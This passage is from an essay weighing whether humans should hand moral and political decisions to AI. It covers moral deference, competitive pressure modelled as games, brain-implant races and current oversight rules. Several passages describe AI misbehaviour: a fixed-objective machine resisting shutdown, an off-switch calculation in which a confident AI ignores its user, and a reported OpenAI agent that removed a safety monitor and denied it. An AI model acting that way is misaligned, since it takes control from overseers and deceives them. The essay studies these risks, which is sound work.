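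Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs do better philosophy than the best humans, and designing tests of philosophical ability. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, explain why this is difficult. When two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, a biopsy can show who is right, but there is no comparable test for moral philosophers who disagree about euthanasia, and their profession has no agreed answer.

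In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives "maybe 60% odds" that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He places current models above most undergraduates and somewhat below doctoral students. In one of his plans, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best of these AIs grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce.

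Small errors could add up over generations. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of choosing successors that are better rather than just more persuasive, the chance that ten generations all choose correctly is only about 60 percent (0.95 to the tenth power). Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, also doubted that AIs could grade other AIs well enough. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ladder might never lead to a single answer, because an ideal follower of Kant may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian.

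He prefers a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligences that form beliefs in different ways, test them on subjects such as mathematics and forecasting, and trust the best performers on moral questions. The advantage is that the test answers can be checked, but two AIs could forecast equally well even if only one cared about animals' pain. Russell similarly argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his book, that a machine's goals don't change just because it becomes more capable. For example, a self-driving car that becomes a better driver doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

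Another problem discussed on the podcast was how to grade moral conclusions that seem bizarre. If graders mark them down, they will train AIs to agree with them, which defeats the purpose because Bentham's Bulldog expects the correct morality to look bizarre. If graders don't mark them down, they may be unable to tell a moral discovery from a malfunction. He proposes that people first establish that the AI is good at philosophy, then ask it whether its conclusions are objectively true. But the AI's answer won't help if people can't independently establish its skill at philosophy.

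His fallback is that AI only needs to be better than humans. That is much easier to achieve, but he accepts that merely improved versions of current models would probably miss most of the value at stake. People could use such models as administrators while keeping the power to replace them.

### Whether democracy is already a handoff

Bentham's Bulldog points out that citizens already hand power to elected representatives, and argues that wise AIs might use it better. But voters can dismiss representatives, and representatives have to obey the courts and live under the laws they pass.

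Schuster and Kilov distinguish two reasons for accepting a decision you disagree with. You may think the decision-maker is probably right, as when you trust a surgeon, or you may accept the procedure as fair, as when your candidate loses an election. An elected government can make mistakes and remain legitimate because its opponents get another chance at the next election. To accept a ruling AI's decisions for either reason, people who disagreed with them would need good evidence that the AI was right, which is hard to get in ethics, or a fair procedure for replacing it.

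Bentham's Bulldog partly agrees. He thinks an early handoff should ideally include a legal way for humans to take power back, similar to a constitutional convention. In the interview, he and Moorhouse discussed whether humans should instead "tie ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, so that they couldn't change their minds.

A legal right to take power back might be of little use once AI ran the courts, the police and the electricity supply. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people controlling a superintelligence would be "like a fern controlling General Motors". People would need the right most if the AI proved untrustworthy, but only a trustworthy AI would be likely to honour it.

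### Following moral advice without understanding it

Even if people knew that an AI was right about morality, it isn't obvious that they should simply do what it told them. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses someone who wonders whether eating meat is wrong, asks a friend, and accepts her answer without being given any reasons. Many philosophers find it odd to trust the friend on this question, though they don't object to trusting her about whether animals feel pain.

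Hills explains this by distinguishing knowledge from understanding. If you understand why something is wrong, you can explain it in your own words and work out what to think about similar cases. You learn to do this through practice, as you learn to ride a bicycle, so nobody can give you the ability just by telling you the answer. If a shopkeeper gives the right change only because someone told him to, he does the right thing, but Hills thinks his action lacks moral worth because he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

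Enoch (2014) argues instead, in *A defense of moral deference*, that refusing to defer to somebody who is more likely to be right exposes other people to a greater risk of being wronged. That seems the better argument when the stakes are high. If a minister has to divide a scarce vaccine, for example, a fair division matters more to patients than the moral worth of her action.

Hills accepts some exceptions too. She describes a case from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which a man sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should take women's word for what is sexist. Someone struck by our history of moral catastrophes might think humanity is in a similar position.

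But the man has good reason to think that the women know more than he does, and he may learn to see what they see. *Rage against the authority machines* stresses that people who understand why something is wrong can deal better with new situations. A society that followed an AI's moral rulings for fifty years without understanding them would have trouble noticing if the rulings went wrong. This deskilling would weaken the ability people most need to judge whether to keep following the AI.

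### If there are no moral facts

The argument so far has mostly assumed that there are moral facts for AI to discover. If there aren't any, Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to act like a parliament of the moral theories that people would accept after ideal reflection. In his example, totalists hold 50 percent of the seats, critical-level theorists hold 20 percent, and people who see no moral reason to create extra happy lives hold the other 30 percent.

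He expects the result to be far better, by the standards of each theory, than a future run by humans. This is optimistic, because the totalists' favourite plan in the earlier example scored −4,000 for the critical-level theorists. Sharing out the seats also leaves open whether the members should vote, bargain or divide up the galaxies, and each method leads to a different future.

People's views may never converge either. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* suggests that reflection could leave us with as many stable moral outlooks as there are people. An AI would have to decide how long people should reflect, with what information and in whose company. If there are no moral facts, there might be no correct way to decide this. And if Chang is right about hard choices, even a perfect philosopher would sometimes find no best option.

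Bentham's Bulldog replies that we have reason to do what we would want if we knew more. If your drink is poisoned and you don't know it, you have reason not to drink it. But avoiding the poison serves an aim you already have, which is to stay alive. Overruling people on the grounds that reflection would change their aims is harder to justify. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith keeps human endorsement as the standard and wants AIs to be good at the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection.

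If there are no moral facts, AI could still be an excellent negotiator between people with different values. But people don't normally give a negotiator permanent power over them, and they would have good reason to keep the right to reject any deal it proposes.

### AI as an adviser

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose software that gives moral advice based on its user's values. Someone who cares about animals but can't investigate every restaurant could ask it to find one that serves no factory-farmed meat. It could question people who have no moral theory and work out rules from their answers. Experts would add basic filters to stop it from recommending murder or theft.

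The AI's advice might still surprise people. If it told a committed utilitarian to give half his income to charity, he might give a third, or conclude that he wasn't a utilitarian after all. When people adjust their principles and judgements until they fit together, they reach what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Erler and Müller mention another version, proposed by Lara and Deckers, in which the AI asks its user Socratic questions to make them think harder.

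An AI adviser can influence people more than they realise. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants decided whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and ChatGPT's advice swayed them whether or not it came with an argument. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which used 18 dilemmas, found instead that unexplained advice had less effect than advice with reasons, which influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites evidence that newer versions of ChatGPT lean towards utilitarian answers, which users may not notice. A popular AI adviser could therefore change a society's values without anyone having agreed to hand moral decisions over to it.

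Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers how much weight to give such advice. If an AI is more reliable than you, mixing in your own opinion may make you less accurate, as it did for the reviewer who overrode the AI on scans. Lange still thinks an AI's verdict should be one reason among others. He would normally defer to a reliable AI, but would reconsider if:

- the question fell outside the area where people had tested it;
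- it showed bias or repeated errors;
- an equally reliable authority disagreed;
- he had evidence that it had probably missed.

Lange writes about expert questions such as medical diagnosis. On controversial moral questions, nobody has a test that could validate the AI, and thoughtful authorities usually disagree, so his rules would rarely allow anyone to defer automatically to the AI there.

Bentham's Bulldog's best objection to AI advisers is that people ignore them. Many people conclude that eating meat is wrong and carry on eating it. He expects that if AI told us to take wild animals seriously, we would mostly do nothing. That is believable, but it makes it hard to imagine people voluntarily handing moral decisions to AI. People who reject an AI's advice about animals are unlikely to give it the power to act on that advice against their wishes. He answers that people already accept that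 future generations with different values will take over. But people raise those generations themselves, and they can't avoid being succeeded by somebody.

### The order of steps

If a town lets AI run its buses and the timetable is terrible, people get wet at bus stops, complain, and put someone else in charge. Now suppose the town lets AI decide how much old people's comfort matters compared with children's education, and its schools teach the answer. If the AI is wrong, people may sincerely agree with it thirty years later. They would be just as satisfied if it had been right, so their satisfaction wouldn't show whether it was.

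A town can recover from a bad timetable because its residents still want to get home on time. But if people make a mistake in handing their values to machines, they may no longer want to reverse it. Humans therefore have a reason to decide how much to delegate, and to check that they can take decisions back, before they hand over any values.

Giubilini and Savulescu discuss the related bootstrapping problem. People who change their own moral capacities, for example with drugs, have no independent standpoint from which to judge the result. An AI with the wrong values might also resist correction. Russell points out that a machine pursuing a fixed objective has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective if it is off.

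The distinction between tasks and values isn't always clear. Some tasks can't be undone, such as the sale of Peter's mother's house, and values can sometimes be revised, as when people leave the strict sects they were brought up in. Parents and schools have always shaped children's values, and an AI that only plans bus routes still has to weigh one neighbourhood against another. The argument therefore supports delegating in a cautious order rather than a strict ban, and it allows people to hand over moral decisions at the end. Bentham's Bulldog himself recommends a similar order, starting with low-stakes tests and a period of consultation.

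But he doubts that leaving power with humans, who might later pass it to AI, is any safer than giving it to AI, which might later pass it back. Humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. However, while people keep control, they can learn from how AI uses limited authority and hand over more if it does well. After a full handoff, they would need the AI's agreement to correct any problems they found.

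### The cost of waiting

Let *p* be the chance that a handoff now would go well, and *q* the chance if people wait and learn more. Let *r* be the risk that humans ruin the future while they wait, and *c* the share of the future's value lost to the delay itself. If a failed handoff is worth nothing, waiting is better when *q* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *c*) is greater than *p*.

For distant galaxies, *c* is tiny. Anyone leaving Earth today could travel at most about 16 billion light years, and the expansion of the universe shrinks that radius by roughly one light year every year. The reachable volume therefore falls by about one part in five billion a year, or one part in five million over a thousand years of delay. Ignoring *c*, if waiting raised the chance of success from 60 to 80 percent, waiting would be worthwhile as long as *r* was below 25 percent.

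Waiting would do more harm in the near term. People will die of diseases that a wiser government might have cured sooner, and tens of billions of animals will pass through farms every year. The size of *r* is also uncertain, since a dictator could use AI to make his values permanent before any careful handoff. But people too reckless to wait safely would probably also hand off decisions recklessly, so whatever raises *r* is likely to lower *p*.

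Bentham's Bulldog also warns against locking in today's values. He asks us to imagine the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society. If we don't lock in our values, they will drift until they look alien to us, so he thinks we can't object to a handoff just because it would change them.

Keeping humans in charge wouldn't lock in their current values, however, because people keep changing their minds. How values change also matters. Most parents would rather their grandchildren disagreed with them after hearing the arguments than because a company had adjusted an AI. Bentham's Bulldog is probably right that humans can't direct everything for millions of years, but that doesn't mean they need to give up control this century.

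### Machines that defer, and a long reflection

"The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, shows why the kind of machine Russell favours, one that is uncertain about what people want, could let people stop it.

Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 30 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. If the machine asks first and the user knows what she wants, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so asking is worth 7 on average. The machine therefore serves her better by leaving her in control.

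This reason to defer weakens as the machine becomes more confident. If it is 99 percent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9. If she also gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking is worth only about 8.9, so the machine does better to ignore her. By this reasoning, a very capable AI with an error-prone user could take over decisions that nobody had agreed to give it, unless its designers prevented it. A machine that serves human preferences would also protect animals and digital minds only as far as people cared about them, which is what Bentham's Bulldog fears.

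The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose a "long reflection". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future is best, and only then do anything irreversible on a large scale. Ordinary life would continue in the meantime. The economist Robin Hanson objects that preventing everyone from acting early would require something like a world government, which might never give up its power. Forethought, where MacAskill works, has a looser aim called "viatopia", a state of the world that is very likely to lead to a very good future, even if nobody yet knows what that future should contain.

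These proposals would have different effects if a reflective AI concluded that factory farming was a moral catastrophe. After a handoff, the AI could close the farms whether or not people agreed. An AI adviser would explain its reasons, but people might keep eating factory-farmed chicken. Russell's machine would help run the farms for as long as people wanted that on balance. A long reflection would allow people to close the farms before it ended, because they could reopen them if closing them proved to be a mistake.

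## Whether the choice can stay in human hands under competition

A long reflection works only if everyone waits for it to finish, and people can decide what to delegate only if they can realistically refuse. Competition may take away the choice of whether to merge or delegate. If a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, every company may end up handing decisions to AI, whatever its managers would prefer. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this pressure in their account of gradual disempowerment.

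Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. He explains that his company competes anyway because he believes that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Every competitor can make the same argument about the others.

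### A game with two firms

Suppose two insurers share a market worth $20 million a year. Each can spend $2 million on staff to review the AI's decisions on important claims, or let the AI decide alone. Unreviewed mistakes cost an insurer $5 million in lawsuits and lost goodwill. But customers like quick answers, so if only one firm lets the AI decide alone, it wins three quarters of the market. The table gives the profits in millions, with firm A's first.

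| | B reviews | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| A delegates | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B reviews, A earns 8 by reviewing and 10 by delegating. If B delegates, A earns 3 by reviewing and 5 by delegating. Whatever B does, A earns more by delegating, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both delegate and earn 5, although each would have earned 8 if both had kept their reviewers.

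A promise to keep reviewing wouldn't help, because either firm would gain 2 by breaking it. A fine of 3 for delegating without review would remove that gain. It cuts A's profit from delegating to 7 if B reviews and 2 if B delegates, and in either case A would earn more by reviewing. Both firms then review, neither pays the fine, and each earns 3 more than before. Any fine above 2 works if the regulator catches every offender. If it catches one in five, the fine has to be above 10.

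The result depends on the insurers playing only once. If they compete every year and can see what the other does, each might keep reviewing for as long as its rival does. A firm that stopped reviewing would earn 10 instead of 8 in the first year, but only 5 in every later year. It does better to keep reviewing if it values next year's profit at least 40 percent as much as this year's. That won't work if firms can't observe one another, or if a single year's lead could decide the contest permanently, which is what companies racing towards superintelligence may fear.

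The outcome also depends on who pays for the AI's mistakes. If the $5 million falls on customers whose claims were wrongly rejected, each insurer earns $10 million when both delegate, and neither wants its reviewers back. Competition isn't forcing them to delegate in this case, and they would probably lobby against the rule. A court could instead make each insurer pay $8 million for unreviewed mistakes, and both would then choose human review without any rule about delegation.

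Finally, human review has to be worth keeping. If AI improved until its unreviewed mistakes cost only $1 million, two firms that delegated would earn $9 million each and lose nothing by ending human review. Reviewers often overrule AI badly, so competition will sometimes remove oversight that was doing no good.

The game shows that two separate firms can lose an option they would both like to keep. But a government with authority over both can still choose it for them, so competition between firms doesn't take the choice away from people altogether. Competition between governments is harder to deal with because nobody can fine them.

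### Implants as an arms race

The same thing could happen with enhancement. Suppose two colleagues are competing for a promotion worth $20,000 and have equal chances, so each can expect $10,000 on average. An implant costs $4,000, counting the medical risk, and gives its owner a 90 percent chance against a colleague without one. If only one of them gets it, she can expect $14,000 ($18,000 minus the cost of the implant) and her colleague $2,000. If both get it, their chances are equal again and each can expect $6,000. Each does better with an implant whatever the other does, so both have surgery and end up $4,000 worse off than if neither had.

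Turner and Schneider worry that schools, employers or governments might require enhancements and use them to track people and collect data. They also consider the possibility that only the wealthiest could afford them, which would create an intellectual gap between rich and poor. In the game, a colleague who couldn't afford the implant would be left with $2,000 and no choice to make. Turner and Schneider point out that transhumanists have always said enhancement should be optional, but it could remain optional in law while becoming very hard to refuse.

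Some advantages don't disappear when everyone has them. Being able to read no longer sets a clerk apart, but a literate society is much better off than an illiterate one. If the implant also made each colleague $5,000 a year more productive, and they kept the money, both would end up with 11 instead of 10. The harm done by the race therefore depends on how much of the benefit comes from being ahead of other people. The benefit in Musk's argument is keeping up with machines, which wouldn't cancel out. But if merged people would fall behind AI anyway, their remaining advantage would be mostly over one another.

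A race among workers to get implants is hypothetical, because no implant yet improves a healthy person's thinking. But it would be harder to escape than the insurers' game, because an insurer can rehire its reviewers, while a worker can't easily have an implant removed and may depend on the company that maintains it. That is a good reason to make rules before the race starts.

In 2006 Wisconsin banned anyone from requiring another person to have a microchip implanted, with a penalty of up to $10,000 for each day of a violation. California passed a similar law on identification chips the following year. These laws would stop an employer from demanding a chip but not from promoting people who chose to get one, which would be enough to pressure other employees to do the same. Sports authorities go further by banning performance-enhancing drugs outright and testing athletes. A similar ban would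 be hard to justify for a device that also lets paralysed people work.

### Which humans decide

Suppose Nadia applies for a warehouse job and doesn't get an interview because an AI system rejects her application. The system rejects half of all suitable applicants, and nobody reads the applications it rejects. The personnel manager chose the system knowingly and can switch it off tomorrow, so a human has decided what to delegate, but Nadia had no say in that decision.

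The area has six warehouses. If each chose applicants in its own way and independently rejected half of the suitable ones, the chance of all six rejecting Nadia would be 1 in 64. If they all rent the same software and it gives her the same result every time, the chance is 1 in 2. Each manager may have made a reasonable choice, but together they may have shut her out of every warehouse in the area without any of them deciding to.

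Several parties could claim the right to decide. The manager uses the system and knows the job best, but she doesn't bear the consequences of a wrong rejection, and her employer may not let her read applications by hand. The AI company sets limits for all its customers, although nobody elected it. Voters can protect Nadia even if she has no bargaining power, but legislation is slow and applies only within one country. States can make agreements with one another, but some don't answer to their citizens.

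The technology industry disagrees about this too. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta want individuals to control AI, while a group led by Anthropic thinks only centralised control can keep AI from empowering authoritarian rulers. This simplifies both positions. Neither giving everyone a personal AI nor leaving AI with a few careful companies would get Nadia's application read. She needs a say over the rules that managers have to follow, and for most people that means voting and the law.

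### What the rules keep for humans

The main rules and proposals reserve different decisions for different people:

| Rule or proposal | What it keeps for humans | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overruling or stopping high-risk systems | Public authorities, from December 2027 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Users' own choices, correction and shutdown | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's draft code | Setting goals, correction and shutdown | Microsoft, from 2027 |
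| Amodei's plan | Whether a much stronger model helps build the next | Government, if it becomes law |
| UK's proposed compact | Control of AI in general | Nobody yet |

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, reverse their output and stop them. Employers and other organisations that use these systems must assign the oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical features, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

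These duties are not compulsory yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the obligations whose dates the original proposal changed. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

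Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks at most €300 million. If regulators caught one offender in five, its expected fine would be at most €60 million, and some companies might save more than that by skipping oversight. Regulators can also order a system off the market, which may be the more effective threat.

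On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and made human agency one of the document's five central values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

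Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example of what a model should do when it thinks its user is making a mistake. If a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help her think again, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This is nearly the opposite of letting AI act on the values people would have after ideal reflection. Models must also support correction and shutdown, and they may not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task to another system.

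OpenAI enforces the Spec mainly by training its models to follow it, and admits that the models don't yet fully do so. Constantin reports that a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* argues that publishing the rules lets people question how AI treats them. That is useful, but a customer who catches a model breaking the Spec can only complain or leave, and OpenAI can rewrite the Spec whenever it likes.

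Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists limits that neither users nor the businesses running the models could lift, including bans on helping with cyberattacks and on resisting shutdown. The models would have to keep to the goals people gave them, and any AI they delegated work to would have to obey limits at least as strict. The code gives "authorised people" the right to correct a model or shut it down, and they may not include the person affected by a decision.

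BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that any violation of the draft code counts as a failure, even if the model finishes its task. Microsoft also states that its AI isn't conscious and rejects the idea that models might be entitled to rights. It has therefore decided for itself the question about digital minds that Bentham's Bulldog thinks most of the future's value may depend on. The company asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to use a revised code from 2027.

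Like the insurers' promises, both company documents may be sincere, but neither changes what a rival gains by delegating more. Amodei's plan would change that. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for US legislation, including outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this wait a speed limit.

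If every company has to wait, none falls behind its rivals by waiting. A 90-day delay leaves the decision with humans only if somebody can block training at the end of it, so that power matters at least as much as the delay. An American law wouldn't bind a laboratory in China, and foreign competition could lead companies to resist the law or move their research abroad.

The British government wants to address that problem through an international agreement. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The statement from his office reserves more for humans than any of the other proposals, but so far it binds nobody. It also does not specify whether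 "humans" means each country's citizens or whoever governs them.

### Laws on brain data

If people got implants, they would also need to keep some control over what the devices recorded. In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity and information drawn from it in its constitution. Guido Girardi, a former senator, sued the American company Emotiv over a headset he had bought, and in 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete the data the headset had collected from him. Individuals can therefore enforce the protection in court.

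American states have mostly added brain data to existing privacy laws. Colorado did so in April 2024 and California that September, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado requires companies to get consent before they process brain data, while California gives people the right to limit how companies use it. Public officials handle most enforcement in both states, so users generally can't sue an implant company for breaking these rules.

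Colorado's law covers neural data only when a company uses or intends to use it to identify someone, so it might not cover a headset that measures boredom without identifying its wearer. Unlike California's law, it also excludes people acting as employees, who are the most exposed to an arms race at work.

These laws let people decide who may collect and use their brain signals, but they do much less to control signals sent into the brain. A company could obey every rule on collecting data and still use an implant to nudge what its user wants. Consent is also weak protection for someone who will lose her job if she refuses, as in the example of the colleagues competing for promotion.

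### Objections to the rules

One objection is that human oversight is often only nominal, as Peter's would be if he had ten seconds to approve each change to his mother's medicines. In a 2022 article, the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable by assigning a person to check them.

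Green would require a public agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the job and that the planned form of oversight works. The agency could then use evidence from many cases, like the hospital that sets a rule on overrides. Article 14 is less demanding than Green's proposal. It requires that overseers be able to understand and reverse a system's output, but an employer could meet that requirement with a reviewer who never reverses anything.

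Rules also cause delays, and people can die as a result. Amodei knows this, since he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. The wait he proposes applies to using a model to build its successor, and the same model could presumably work on medicine in the meantime. Article 14 also doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Delay does the most harm where a rule requires approval for each case, and supporters of such a rule should have to show that the approval catches enough mistakes to justify the delay.

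The last objection is that rules protect the companies that propose them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious, but he wants AI regulated and thinks an unrestrained race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. He doesn't trust the industry to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

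Fixed costs favour large companies. A $2 million audit would take 20 percent of revenue at a start-up earning $10 million, but 0.02 percent at a company earning $10 billion. Exempting small developers would remove much of this problem. Whether a required wait favours the leader depends on what triggers it. If it applies only to models well ahead of those already in use, the leader stops while the others catch up. If every company has to wait after each large improvement of its own, their order stays the same.

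A leader's support for a rule is weak evidence for or against it. Both insurers in the game would ask for the fine because it would free them from a contest neither wanted, but a company hoping to preserve its lead would ask for one too. Karpf's worry about who writes the rules is therefore a good reason to keep AI companies from drafting them alone, but not a reason to have no rules.

### What people say they want

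Polls suggest the public would support some limits. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. In a Pew Research Center survey in 2025, about six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

In the same survey, Pew asked which jobs AI should do. Most people accepted at least a small role for it in forecasting the weather, finding financial crime and developing medicines. But nearly three quarters wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two thirds said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love. A majority also wanted it to have no role in governing the country. People seem to want to keep the decisions they think a person ought to make, however well a machine might make them. Risk doesn't explain the pattern, since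 a mistake in developing a medicine can do far more harm than a mistake in matching a couple.

They are also wary of implants. In a Pew survey from late 2021, 56 percent of American adults thought it would be bad for society if brain chips that let people process information much faster became widespread, and only 13 percent thought it would be good. 78 percent said they wouldn't want one themselves. People gave these answers before anyone had a Neuralink implant.

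About six in ten also expected that most people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became common. Many of those who said no may therefore have doubted that they could keep refusing. A poll taken when nobody has an implant can't show how many people would still refuse once their colleagues had one.
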